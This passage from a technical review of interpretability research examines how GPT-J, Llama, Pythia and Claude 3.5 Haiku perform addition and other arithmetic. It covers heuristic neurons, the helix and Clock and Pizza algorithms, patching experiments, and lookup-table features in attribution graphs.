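The algorithm gave at least one label to 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons. Naganna and colleagues later applied it, with the same threshold, to neurons that matter in symbolic sums, word problems and code alike. It labelled 94 to 100 per cent of those neurons for addition, subtraction and multiplication.

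### How much a label establishes

The score itself has a sound basis. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 ways of scoring how well a description fits a neuron. They checked whether each score changed, as it should, when they randomly deleted half of the labels marking where a concept occurs or added false ones. Only five scores passed both checks. One common method that failed measures only how many of the inputs that activate a neuron most fit the description. It would give a neuron that is active only on pets a perfect score for "animal". The score that Nikankin and colleagues use avoids this problem because its two lists have the same length, which makes it equal to the F1 score, one of the five that passed.

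The score is not corrected for chance. If a neuron's activity were unrelated to a rule, its expected score would be the share of prompts that fit the rule. That share is 5.7 per cent for sums from 150 to 180, so a score of 0.6 is more than ten times the chance level. The share is 34 per cent for the rule that the first number lies between 0 and 100, and 50 per cent for the rule that the first number is even. The same threshold is therefore less strict for broad rules than for narrow ones.

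The number of available rules also matters. The modulo type uses eleven divisors (2 to 9, 11, 13 and 15), which gives 83 residues for each operand and another 83 for the result. Range rules for addition, subtraction and multiplication use overlapping intervals of length 10, 30, 50 and 100. A digit pattern has three places, and if each can hold a digit or a wildcard there are 1,330 patterns, though many can't occur with these numbers. So a neuron with some regular pattern has hundreds of chances to match a rule. To judge the 91 per cent, it would help to know how often the same algorithm labels neurons that have no effect on arithmetic.

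With such a large set of rules, one neuron can also get several labels. Neuron 9208 in layer 31 promotes the numbers from 250 to 259 most strongly. For addition, it has the labels "240 to 270", "250 to 300" and "5 as the tens digit". Counting labels therefore overstates the number of separate mechanisms.

The most important limitation for the comparison with the Fourier account is that the algorithm ranks the prompts and ignores the size of the differences between them. Suppose a neuron's activation follows a smooth wave of period 10 in the second number, so that it is highest when that number ends in 8, slightly lower for 7 and 9, and lowest for 3. If $k$ prompts have a second number ending in 8, they are the neuron's top $k$ prompts. The neuron then gets a perfect score of 1 and counts as a digit-pattern heuristic, even though it is effectively a Fourier feature. Similarly, a neuron that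 follows one broad wave over the operands can count as a range heuristic. The labels therefore show which prompts activate a neuron most, but they don't distinguish a neuron with an on-off rule from one that follows a wave.

About 290 of the 3,200 neurons fit no rule. One of these, neuron 14024 in layer 22, matters for addition, but its top number tokens, such as 844, 839, 568 and 216, have no evident pattern. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that such neurons may also belong to the bag of heuristics and follow rules that people haven't recognised. This may be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because the classification can't count against the theory if neurons that match no rule are also compatible with it. The knockout experiments are stronger evidence because their results could have contradicted the theory.

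### Knocking out one rule at a time

If a heuristic neuron helps with prompts that fit its rule, removing it should damage those prompts more than others. For each rule, the team drew 100 correctly answered prompts that fit it and 100 that did not. They then set the activation of every neuron with that label to zero and measured accuracy on both groups. These are the average accuracies after the knockout:

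| Operator | Prompts that fit the rule (%) | Prompts that do not fit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56 | 86 |
| Subtraction | 64 | 88 |
| Multiplication | 80 | 89 |
| Division | 78 | 91 |

Nikankin and colleagues report an average drop of 29 points, from 95 per cent, on fitting prompts. The difference between the two groups is 30 points for addition and 24 for subtraction, so the labels predict fairly well where the damage occurs for these operators. For multiplication the difference is only 9 points.

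Accuracy on fitting prompts stays well above zero, and the team offer two reasons. Some neurons are inactive on many prompts that fit their rule, so removing them makes no difference there. Each prompt also fits many rules, so if the neurons for results from 150 to 180 are removed, others still promote 158. The theory predicts the second effect, but this experiment alone can't separate it from the first.

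The damage to prompts that do not fit the rule is harder to interpret. It may occur because some neurons have several labels, so removing every neuron labelled "250 to 300" also removes some that respond to the tens digit. It may also occur because some neurons match their rules only loosely. A neuron with a score of 0.6 has two-fifths of its top prompts outside its rule. Setting an activation to zero also removes the constant part of a neuron's contribution, which later layers may depend on for every prompt.

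### Knocking out the rules for one prompt

The second experiment started from prompts instead of rules. For each correctly answered prompt, the team listed all the rules that its operands and correct answer fit. For "226-68=", the list would include an even first number, a result from 150 to 180 and a result that ends in 8. They removed the neurons with the highest matching scores for those rules, up to a fixed number, and checked whether the answer changed. For comparison, they removed the same number of neurons chosen at random from those whose rules the prompt does not fit.

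Removing the matching neurons lowered accuracy far more than removing other important arithmetic neurons, so damage to the circuit alone can't explain the difference. This held in all four models, and the effect was stronger in the two Llama models than in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The result is the best evidence for the heuristic account because it shows that the labels let the researchers identify, from the numbers in a problem alone, a small group of neurons on which the answer depends.

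Still, the experiment doesn't test every part of the claim. For rules about results, the matching score already includes the neuron's contribution to the correct answer, so a neuron that scores highly for "150 to 180" tends to raise the right token when the answer lies in that interval. Removing many such neurons should lower the logit of "158" whatever process activated them. If the neurons carried out parts of a trigonometric calculation, the ones that contribute most to 158 would also be among those whose labels fit 158, and the knockout would have much the same effect.

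### Heuristics during training

A model might first learn one method and later replace it with another. Nikankin and colleagues looked for this in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. They analysed the final copy, from step 143,000, and earlier ones at intervals of 10,000 steps back to step 23,000, the earliest copy with what they considered good arithmetic performance.

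They measured what share of the final model's heuristic neurons already had the same label at each earlier checkpoint. The share rose gradually over training, without the sudden jump that Nanda and colleagues saw in their grokking network. The earlier checkpoints also contained heuristic neurons that later lost their labels. To measure how much these mattered, the team computed the circuit's faithfulness at each checkpoint, once with all its heuristic neurons and once with only those that kept their labels to the end. On average, the lasting neurons accounted for 79 per cent of the total heuristic contribution.

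Finally, they repeated the knockout by prompt at each stage, on 50 correctly answered prompts for each operator. They removed 5, 10 or 25 matching neurons per layer. Removing 25 per layer, or 450 across the 18 layers of Pythia-6.9B's circuit, was enough to bring accuracy close to zero at every stage. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced accuracy much less.

On their project page, the researchers conclude that another, algorithmic mechanism is unlikely. The result counts against a second mechanism in other neurons, because such a mechanism should have kept some answers correct after the knockout. It doesn't count against an algorithm that runs through the heuristic neurons themselves. It also doesn't cover the first 23,000 steps, when the model was learning its first sums and could have developed and then lost an earlier method.

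Pythia-6.9B is also poor at arithmetic. After full training, it gets 30 per cent of additions right, 27 per cent of multiplications and 4 per cent of subtractions. It reaches 75 per cent on division, but half of the allowed division problems have the answer 0. The experiments use only correctly answered prompts, so for subtraction they describe how the model solves the few problems it gets right. How Llama 3 8B came to get 96 per cent of subtractions right remains an open question.

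### Independent rules or stages of one process

Nikankin and colleagues call the heuristics a "bag", describing them as unrelated and their combination as unordered. This is a claim about how the neurons work together as well as what each one does, and neither knockout tests the first part directly. A researcher could test it by removing the neurons for two rules, first separately and then together, and checking whether the separate changes in the logits add up to the combined change. If later neurons depend on earlier ones, the combined change should differ from the sum.

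Indirect heuristics imply some order, since they supply information that later layers use. The researchers show four randomly chosen heuristic neurons for each operator, sixteen in all. The five with labels only for operands are all in layers 16 and 17, and ten of the eleven with a label for the result are in layer 21 or later. This small sample also suggests that the model first represents properties of the inputs and later properties of the answer.

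The result neurons may also come too late in the model to compute the answer. By layer 19 a linear probe can read the answer more than half the time, and in the Llama model that *Arithmetic in the Wild* examined, an experimenter can swap the answer just after layer 18. Neuron 12439, which responds to results from 150 to 180, is in layer 24, where the residual stream probably already contains much information about the answer. The neuron could be active because earlier layers have worked out that the result is about 158, and it may convert that information into logits for number tokens. Removing it would still cause errors, because the model needs to produce the token as well as calculate the number. If so, the neuron belongs to the output stage, and an explanation of how the model subtracts would have to come from the layers between 16 and 20.

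The rules may also be partial views of something larger, as in the modular-addition networks of He and colleagues. Similarly, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, suggest that heuristic neurons in language models may be single-neuron approximations of circuits that each produce one digit of the answer. Both suggestions are compatible with the knockout results and conflict only with the further claim that the rules have no common plan.

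### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

Nikankin and colleagues say human bias is the main limitation of their work. People defined the rule types by looking at heat maps, where intervals, residues and digits are easy to see. The model may divide numbers in ways that have no short description. The researchers would prefer a method that finds the categories without human judgement.

They also point out that the algorithm tests only a sample of the possible intervals. A neuron that is active when the second number lies between 105 and 205 gets the label "100 to 200", because that is the nearest interval on the list. These errors are small for any one neuron, but they affect the knockout experiments, which use the labels to predict the prompts on which performance should drop.

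Another limit is that all four models receive each number as a single token. A model that receives the digits separately might learn something closer to the column method.

The researchers suggest that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training or architecture, because adjusting a trained model's activations would leave the bag of heuristics in place. Their accuracy figures make this less certain. They say all four models use the same kind of mechanism, yet GPT-J gets 9 per cent of subtractions right, Llama 3 8B gets 96 per cent and Llama 3 70B gets 99 per cent. They say Llama 3 70B has the most developed set of heuristics, and think its size and more modern training may explain this. If so, a bag of heuristics can become very accurate within a familiar architecture, at least for numbers up to 300.

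## The helix and the Clock algorithm in GPT-J

Nikankin and colleagues started with individual neurons and asked what activates each one. Kantamneni and Tegmark first worked out how GPT-J represents a number, then traced that representation through the network to the answer, and examined neurons last.

The test problems were all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent. Each prompt began with a short instruction, such as "Output ONLY a number", because the models did much worse without one.

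### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and collected the residual stream after the first layer. A Fourier transform of these vectors had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, along with strong long-period components. The period-2 spike is prominent with 360 numbers but disappears with 361, probably because an odd count doesn't divide into whole two-step cycles. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this a limitation of the spectrum and rely on later tests instead. That is sensible, since Fu and colleagues found the same spikes in counts of how often each number occurs in text.

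They also used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Along the first of these, the numbers from 0 to 99 lie almost on a straight line, in order. There is a sharp jump at 100, so GPT-J seems to store three-digit numbers differently, which is one reason for keeping the operands below 100.

To capture both the line and the waves, they model the residual stream at a number's token as

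$$h_a^l = C\,B(a)^T$$

$$B(a)=\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]$$

Here $h_a^l$ is the vector for the number $a$ just before layer $l$. $B(a)$ lists nine basis functions: the number itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$ gives each function a direction in the residual stream and a size. With a single period, the points would wind round a straight axis in a helix. With four periods, four circles share one axis, and the researchers call this a generalised helix. The sine with period 2 contributes nothing, because it is zero at every whole number.

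For the number 63, the cosine with period 2 is −1, which marks the number as odd. Like every number that ends in 3, it is at 216 degrees on the circle of period 5 and at 108 degrees on the circle of period 10. It is at 226.8 degrees on the circle of period 100, a position that no other number from 0 to 99 has. The short periods therefore give the last digit, while the line and the long period give the size.

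### Testing the fit by patching

Kantamneni and Tegmark used linear regression to fit $C$ separately at each layer. Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so the vector at the first number's token depends on $a$ but not on $b$, and there are only 100 different vectors to fit at each layer.

They used activation patching to test whether GPT-J uses the helix, since a close fit alone would not show this. Suppose the original prompt is "3+63=" and the altered prompt is "40+63=". They run GPT-J on the altered prompt, but replace the vector at the first number with the one the fitted helix gives for 3, and record how much the logit of "66" rises. If the helix leaves out something that addition needs, the logit will rise less than it does with the model's actual vector for 3. They averaged the rise over 100 pairs of prompts, using only sums that GPT-J gets right.

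They compared the helix with three other ways of compressing the vector. One keeps its first nine PCA components, another is a polynomial with the powers of $a$ from 1 to 9, and the last is the helix without its linear term. The table gives the largest rise at any layer, for addition and five other tasks:

| Task | Actual vector | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
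| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x, given x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86 per cent of the effect of the actual vector, compared with 74 per cent for PCA and 37 per cent for the polynomial. PCA is a demanding comparison because it takes its nine directions from the model's own vectors. But it chooses the directions along which the vectors vary most, whether or not the model uses that variation in sums, so the result shows that addition depends more on the line and the circles than on those directions. Most of the effect comes from the circles, since dropping the linear term reduces it by only 0.38.

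The researchers had chosen the long period, 100, with some caution, but it worked best when they allowed only one circle. The best pair was 10 and 100, and the best three were 5, 10 and 100.

Two controls count against the possibility that the helix succeeded merely because its nine functions are flexible enough to fit anything. The researchers fitted the helix to 80 per cent of the numbers and patched with the other 20 per cent, and it still beat PCA. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, so that each vector had the wrong label, the resulting helix had no useful effect. They also fitted a circle of period 100 without the numbers that end in 3, then projected those numbers onto it. The projected numbers landed about where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95.

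Patching shows that the helix contains most of the information the model needs for addition. In a test of whether the model can add without it, removing only the helix's directions from the residual stream damaged performance about as much as removing the whole vector.

The helix does well with only a few periods, which suggests that GPT-J stores the last digit in a smoother code than a table with ten separate entries. If GPT-J used ten unrelated directions, one for each digit, the code would vary as strongly at periods 3.3 and 2.5 as at 10 and 5, but the helix leaves out 3.3 and 2.5 and still does well.

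Later work found evidence of the number code in other models. Štefánik and colleagues trained wave-based classifiers to decode numbers from each layer of six models, using ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. In most cases, accuracy was above 90 per cent. The results extend the 2025 paper's account of how models store numbers, but the study didn't test how models add them.

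### Tasks on which PCA does better

PCA beats the helix on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation x − a = 0. On division, even the polynomial does as well as the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model's representation of numbers probably has further structure that the helix doesn't capture.

The equation is the most informative of these tasks because its answer is $a$ itself, which the model only has to copy. The helix recovers 68 per cent of the full effect on this task and PCA recovers 71 per cent, so even copying a number depends on parts of the vector that neither captures.

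On a − 23 the helix recovers 95 per cent, more than on addition. GPT-J gets 89.6 per cent of these problems right, although Nikankin and colleagues measured 9 per cent for its subtractions in general. The two teams tested the model under quite different conditions, and the instruction in the prompt, the smaller numbers and the fixed 23 may all contribute to the gap.

### The four proposed stages

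Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in four stages, following the Clock algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in a small network:

1. The first layers turn $a$ and $b$ into helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for $a+b$, with some help from attention.
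4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads turn that helix into logits.

For "3+63=", both numbers are at 108 degrees on the circle of period 10. Their angles add up to 216 degrees, the position of 6. On the circle of period 100, 10.8 and 226.8 degrees add up to 237.6, the position of 66. On the circle of period 2, both numbers are at 180 degrees because they are odd, and their angles add up to a full turn, the position of even numbers.

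The proposal needs the linear term as well as the circles, because all four periods divide 100. For example, 58 and 158 have the same position on every circle, and only the linear term separates them. The sum is 100 or more in 4,950 of the 10,000 problems. The linear term only has to be accurate enough to tell apart numbers that differ by 100.

### A helix for the sum

The helix fit at the number tokens is evidence for the first stage. It improves sharply after the first layer, which agrees with Nikankin and colleagues' finding that the first MLP matters for arithmetic.

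For the later stages, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the vector at the last position using a helix in $a+b$, a pair of helices in $a$ and $b$, or all three together. Three helices have 27 basis functions, so they also tested PCA with 27 dimensions for comparison. At some layers the $a+b$ helix, with only nine basis functions, did better than the 27 PCA components.

This is strong evidence that GPT-J has a wave-like code for the sum at the last position. The researchers call it compelling evidence that all three of their models use the Clock algorithm. But the test shows only what the model has computed, so any method of addition that produces the same code would pass. Learning more about the method requires examining the order of events between the inputs and that code.

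### Heads that move the numbers

A component can affect the answer directly, by adding to the logits, or indirectly, by changing what later components do. Activation patching measures the total of both effects. Path patching isolates the direct effect by changing only what the component adds to the final vector, while keeping the input to later layers the same. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured direct effects in GPT-J that add up to 8.20 for the MLPs and 1.20 for the attention layers, so attention contributes fairly little to the logits directly.

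The researchers found that patching 17 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads has 80 per cent of the effect of patching them all. They studied the top 20 heads and sorted them by how much of each head's effect is direct and which helices can replace its output.

- **Eleven heads move the inputs.** Nine are in layers 9 to 14. They attend to the two numbers and write the helices for $a$ and $b$, and their effect is mostly indirect, through later MLPs.
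- **Five heads help with the output.** Four are in layers 24 to 26. They attend to the last position and write the helix for $a+b$ to the logits.
- **Four heads are mixed.** They are in layers 15 to 18, attend to both numbers and to the last position, and write all three helices.

To test this sorting, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced each head's output with the helices that its group is supposed to write. They also stopped the five output heads from influencing any later component. With these changes, the 20 heads kept almost 80 per cent of their original effect. When they treated none of the heads as mixed, the figure was 70 per cent.

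This supports the second stage well. It also narrows down where the addition happens, because the important heads mostly move the inputs or pass on a finished sum. The four mixed heads are the exception. They may do part of the combining, since they work in the layers where the sum takes shape and receive input from both the moving heads and the MLPs.

### MLPs that build the sum and MLPs that read it out

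Patching 11 of the 28 MLPs at the last position is enough to get 95 per cent of the effect of patching them all. These are the MLPs in layers 14 to 27, except layers 15, 24 and 25.

The MLPs in this group differ from layer 19 on in two measurements. When a helix for $a+b$ replaces an MLP's output, the share of the MLP's effect that remains grows from layer 14 to layer 18 and falls from layer 19. The share of the effect that is direct is small up to layer 18 and larger afterwards. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the earlier MLPs build the helix for the sum and the later ones convert it into logits.

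Nikankin and colleagues' sample of heuristic neurons suggests a similar division in Llama 3 8B, with operands first and results later. The agreement is more convincing because neither team designed its experiment to check the other's.

### One neuron in a hundred

The researchers next studied single neurons, because an MLP's outputs alone can't show what inputs it uses. Each MLP in GPT-J has 16,384 neurons, and patching them one at a time would take too long, so the researchers used attribution patching. This method estimates the effect of a patch from the gradient, the rate at which the answer's logit changes as the neuron's value changes.

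When all but the top 4,587 neurons (1 per cent) were held at their average, GPT-J still completed 80 per cent of prompts correctly. The patching experiments use only sums that the full model gets right, so the 80 per cent should probably be compared with a perfect score, not with GPT-J's usual accuracy. Nearly three-quarters of the top neurons are in the eleven important MLPs.

The preactivations of these neurons rise and fall regularly with $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. Their most common periods in $a+b$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, the same four as in the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted each neuron with the formula

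$$N(a,b)=\sum_{t\in\{a,\,b,\,a+b\}}\left[c_t\,t+\sum_{T\in\{2,5,10,100\}}c_{Tt}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}(t-d_{Tt})\right)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the preactivation. Each $c$ sets the size of one term, and each $d$ sets where a wave peaks. The formula has a linear term and four waves for each of $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, so it uses 27 adjustable numbers to describe a neuron's 10,000 preactivations. The neurons with the largest effects tended to have the best fits.

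Next they replaced the real preactivations with the fitted ones, still keeping all other neurons at their average. The model achieved about 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real preactivations.

The terms in $a$ and $b$ make up most of the fit in layers 14 to 18, and the terms in $a+b$ make up most of it from layer 19 on, so the neurons' main source of information changes at layer 19. This analysis of the MLPs' inputs finds the same boundary as the earlier analysis of their outputs.

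About 700 of the 4,587 neurons provide 80 per cent of the group's direct effect on the output, and 84 per cent of those 700 come after layer 18. The logit lens shows that each typically promotes and suppresses number tokens at regular intervals. If the largest term in a neuron's fit is a wave in $a+b$, the tokens it promotes often repeat with the same period. But the promoted patterns are not simple sine waves, so the helix describes these neurons' inputs better than their outputs.

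### What the neuron fits leave open

A preactivation is a dot product, so it is a weighted sum of what is in the residual stream. If the residual stream contains helices for $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, every preactivation must have roughly the form of the formula. The 75 per cent result is good evidence that the neurons important for addition receive helices, but it doesn't show what the neurons do with them, because each neuron applies its nonlinear function after the preactivation is computed.

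The activation function could also make a wave look like a rule. With ReLU, a neuron whose preactivation follows a wave of period 10 in $a+b$ could be active only for sums that end in 8, and would then count as a heuristic neuron.

The formula also includes the waves in $a+b$ from the start, so it can't explain how they arise. The Clock needs products such as $\cos a\cos b$, but the formula contains only separate waves. Nanda and colleagues' earlier formula for each neuron in their small network does include products of waves, and it describes the neuron's activation, the value after the nonlinear function. But Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) object in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that this work describes the MLP's inputs and outputs without explaining how the layer turns one into the other.

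Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge the same gap in their own account, since they never located the multiplication of sines and cosines in GPT-J. Without it, the evidence can't separate the Clock from the Pizza algorithm, in which the network works from the midpoint of the two numbers. In fact, the fitted preactivations suit either. Two waves of equal size, one in $a$ and one in $b$, add up to

$$\cos(wa)+\cos(wb)=2\cos\left(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)$$

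where $w$ is the angle between one number and the next. So a neuron that merely adds the two waves already receives a wave in half the sum, scaled by a factor that depends on the difference. This is the starting point of the Pizza algorithm.

Yip and colleagues worked out how the MLP of a Pizza network proceeds from there. They studied a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 59 and confirmed the results on 150 others. The neurons fall into groups, each with a single frequency. Within a group, every neuron receives the half-sum wave with its own shift $\varphi$, and the shifts are spread almost evenly round the circle. ReLU cuts off the negative half of the wave. The neuron then promotes each candidate answer $c$ according to another wave, whose shift is almost exactly $2\varphi$. With very many neurons, and leaving aside the factor that depends on the difference, the total approaches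 an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\frac{2}{3}\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The right-hand side is highest when $c$ is the correct answer. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral with a sum that has one term per neuron, much like estimating the area under a curve with rectangles. Together, the neurons produce the same result as multiplying two inputs, although no single neuron does the multiplication.

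GPT-J might do something similar, since its neurons also receive sums of waves and pass them through a simple nonlinear function. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite this result as an example of the many ways a network could carry out the details. To show that GPT-J uses this method, researchers would need to find groups of neurons whose input shifts are evenly spread and whose output shifts are double their input shifts.

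Tests can distinguish the two algorithms in small networks. In a Pizza network, the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference between the operands, because their midpoint carries little information when they are on opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues scored networks from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less dependence on this difference. Their Pizza network scored 0.17 and their Clock network 0.85. This test might not show which algorithm GPT-J uses. Yip and colleagues found that their networks also use circles with twice the main frequencies, which compensate when the midpoint carries little information, so a Pizza network's logits can look more like a Clock's.

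### Adding along a straight line

Ordinary addition doesn't obviously need circles, because if GPT-J stores numbers along a line, it could add them as lengths. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a preliminary test of why the model might not add this way.

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to the first 50 PCA components of GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99 after the first layer, with an $R^2$ of 0.997. They then tried to do addition by adding the two numbers' positions on the line, and counted a sum as correct if the result was closest to the position of the right answer. For sums below 100, this worked less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J got more than 80 per cent of the same sums right.

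A rough calculation gives the same poor accuracy at addition, even though the line fits so well. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of 28.9. If the line leaves 0.3 per cent of their variance unexplained, a typical reading is off by about 1.6. Two independent errors of that size combine into one of about 2.2, and the total has to be within 0.5 of the right answer. If the errors are normally distributed, that happens about 18 per cent of the time.

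The researchers suggest that the circles protect the model against this kind of error. On a circle of period 10, neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, so a moderate error in the angle doesn't change the digit. They compare this to people adding with decimal digits instead of a slide rule.

The test shows that one straight line, read after the first layer, is too imprecise to give exact answers. But with an error of 2.2, the line can still distinguish 66 from 56 or 76 nearly every time, so combining it with an accurate last digit would be enough. This is close to the division between size and residue that Zhou and colleagues proposed for GPT-2-XL. The test also does not show that the last digit has to come from rotating angles, since a set of narrow rules for last digits would protect against the same errors. Zhou and colleagues also trained a GPT-2-XL from random weights, and it added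 far more precisely than this line does, without visible short-period waves.

### Llama 3.1 8B and the possibility of several methods

The evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. A helix substitutes well for the first number at that number's own token, but at the last position the helix for $a+b$ recovers much less than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B. In a blog post about the paper, Subhash Kantamneni calls it "a considerably worse fit" and says he thinks language models probably use several algorithms together.

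The paper suggests Llama's gated MLPs as a possible reason, since they could support methods that the simpler MLPs of the other two models don't. It also notes that the important neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B have different activation patterns from those in GPT-J. Both points suggest that the detailed account of GPT-J may not apply to Llama, and they cast some doubt on the claim that all three models use the Clock.

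Part of the problem may lie in the helix formula rather than the model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* later examined Llama 3.1 8B and, at layer 18, found waves in the sum with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The helix has no circles of period 20 or 50, so it would miss any information carried at those periods. *Arithmetic in the Wild* also lists the 2025 paper among studies that concentrate on the geometry of numbers without showing how models use it in computation. That criticism is fair about the step from two helices to one, but too harsh about the number code, since patching and ablation show that GPT-J depends on it.

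Kantamneni and Tegmark say the Clock may be one method in an ensemble. They think that models of other sizes may learn different algorithms, and that Gemma 2 9B must need a further procedure to combine digits because it receives each one as a separate token.

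## Lookup-table features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that language models combine several methods of addition. Two papers from Anthropic describe parallel calculations of this kind in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to trace how a model reaches an answer and uses the sum 36+59 as an example. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines the same components in other kinds of text.

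Both papers describe lookup-table features. Each activates on one combination of input properties, such as last digits of 6 and 9, and promotes the corresponding property of the answer, here a last digit of 5.

### Learned features in place of neurons

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Nikankin and colleagues' heat maps cover only arithmetic prompts, so they can't show what else a neuron responds to.

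Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers with units that are easier to interpret. These units are the learned features. Each one works much like a neuron in the key-value description, with a single key that reads the residual stream at one layer. But it has several value vectors, one for the MLP output of its own layer and one for that of every later layer:

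$$\mathbf{a}^{l}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{l}\,\mathbf{x}^{l}\right),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{l}=\sum_{k\le l}W_{dec}^{k\to l}\,\mathbf{a}^{k}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^l$ is the residual stream at layer $l$, $\mathbf{a}^l$ contains the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^l$ is the imitation of the MLP's output. The rows of $W_{enc}$ are the keys and the columns of $W_{dec}$ are the value vectors. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

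Training penalises the transcoder both for differing from the real MLP outputs and for activating features, so it learns to use only a few features at each token. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

The imitation has a normalised error of 21.7 per cent for Haiku. When the researchers replaced every MLP layer in a smaller 18-layer model with its imitation, the top-ranked next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, they add the missing part of each output back as an error term and copy the attention patterns from the real model. The final output then matches the real model's exactly, but the steps that lead to it could still differ.

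### From features to an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the active features influence one another on a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ measures how well its value vectors match the key of $t$, including any route through attention. All the edges into a feature add up to its preactivation. To take invented figures, suppose that a feature for "ends in 6" contributes 0.8 to the 6-and-9 feature and one for "ends in 9" contributes 0.7. If the threshold is 1, both inputs together activate the feature, but neither is enough alone.

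The researchers then remove nodes with little influence, name the remaining features by hand and group similar ones. They can't explain why attention moves information where it does, because they copy the attention patterns instead of modelling them. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

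### Two pathways to 95

To see what the features do during addition, the researchers ran Haiku on the prompt "calc: a+b=" for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activation at the equals sign in operand plots, which follow the heat maps of Nikankin and colleagues. A feature for a particular pair of last digits appears as a grid of dots spaced ten numbers apart in each direction.

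For 36+59, the graph contains one pathway for rough size and another for the last digit:

| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| One operand | A number near 57 | A number that ends in 9 |
| Lookup | Near 36 plus near 60 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The pathways meet in a feature for sums whose last two digits are 95. The last-digit pathway supports 85, 95 and 105, among others, and the rough estimate of 92 is closest to 95, so together they favour 95. If the model simply chose the candidate nearest its rough estimate, an estimate off by less than 5 would still lead to the right answer. Zhou and colleagues proposed a similar division for GPT-2-XL. The division in Haiku is less strict than the table suggests, because Ameisen and colleagues also describe a pathway of intermediate precision.

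Neither pathway needs a carry. A person using the schoolbook method adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1 to the tens column. Haiku's rough pathway estimates the sum of the full numbers, so its estimate already includes whatever the last digits add to the tens.

Yet when Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. They traced its answer in that conversation and found the same input, lookup and sum features as for the shorter prompt. They think the model learned to describe arithmetic from explanations in its training text, but learned to do arithmetic by a separate process. Haiku's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of how it adds.

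### Why addition needs an intermediate step

Ameisen and colleagues argue that lookup-table features follow from the way neurons and learned features work. If a feature reads both operands directly, its preactivation is a contribution $p(a)$ from the first number plus a contribution $q(b)$ from the second. For any such feature,

$$[p(1)+q(4)]+[p(2)+q(3)]=[p(1)+q(3)]+[p(2)+q(4)]$$

If the feature is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, the left side is more than twice the threshold, so at least one bracket on the right must also exceed the threshold. The feature must therefore also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, so it can't be active only for sums of 5. The researchers call this the parallelogram constraint.

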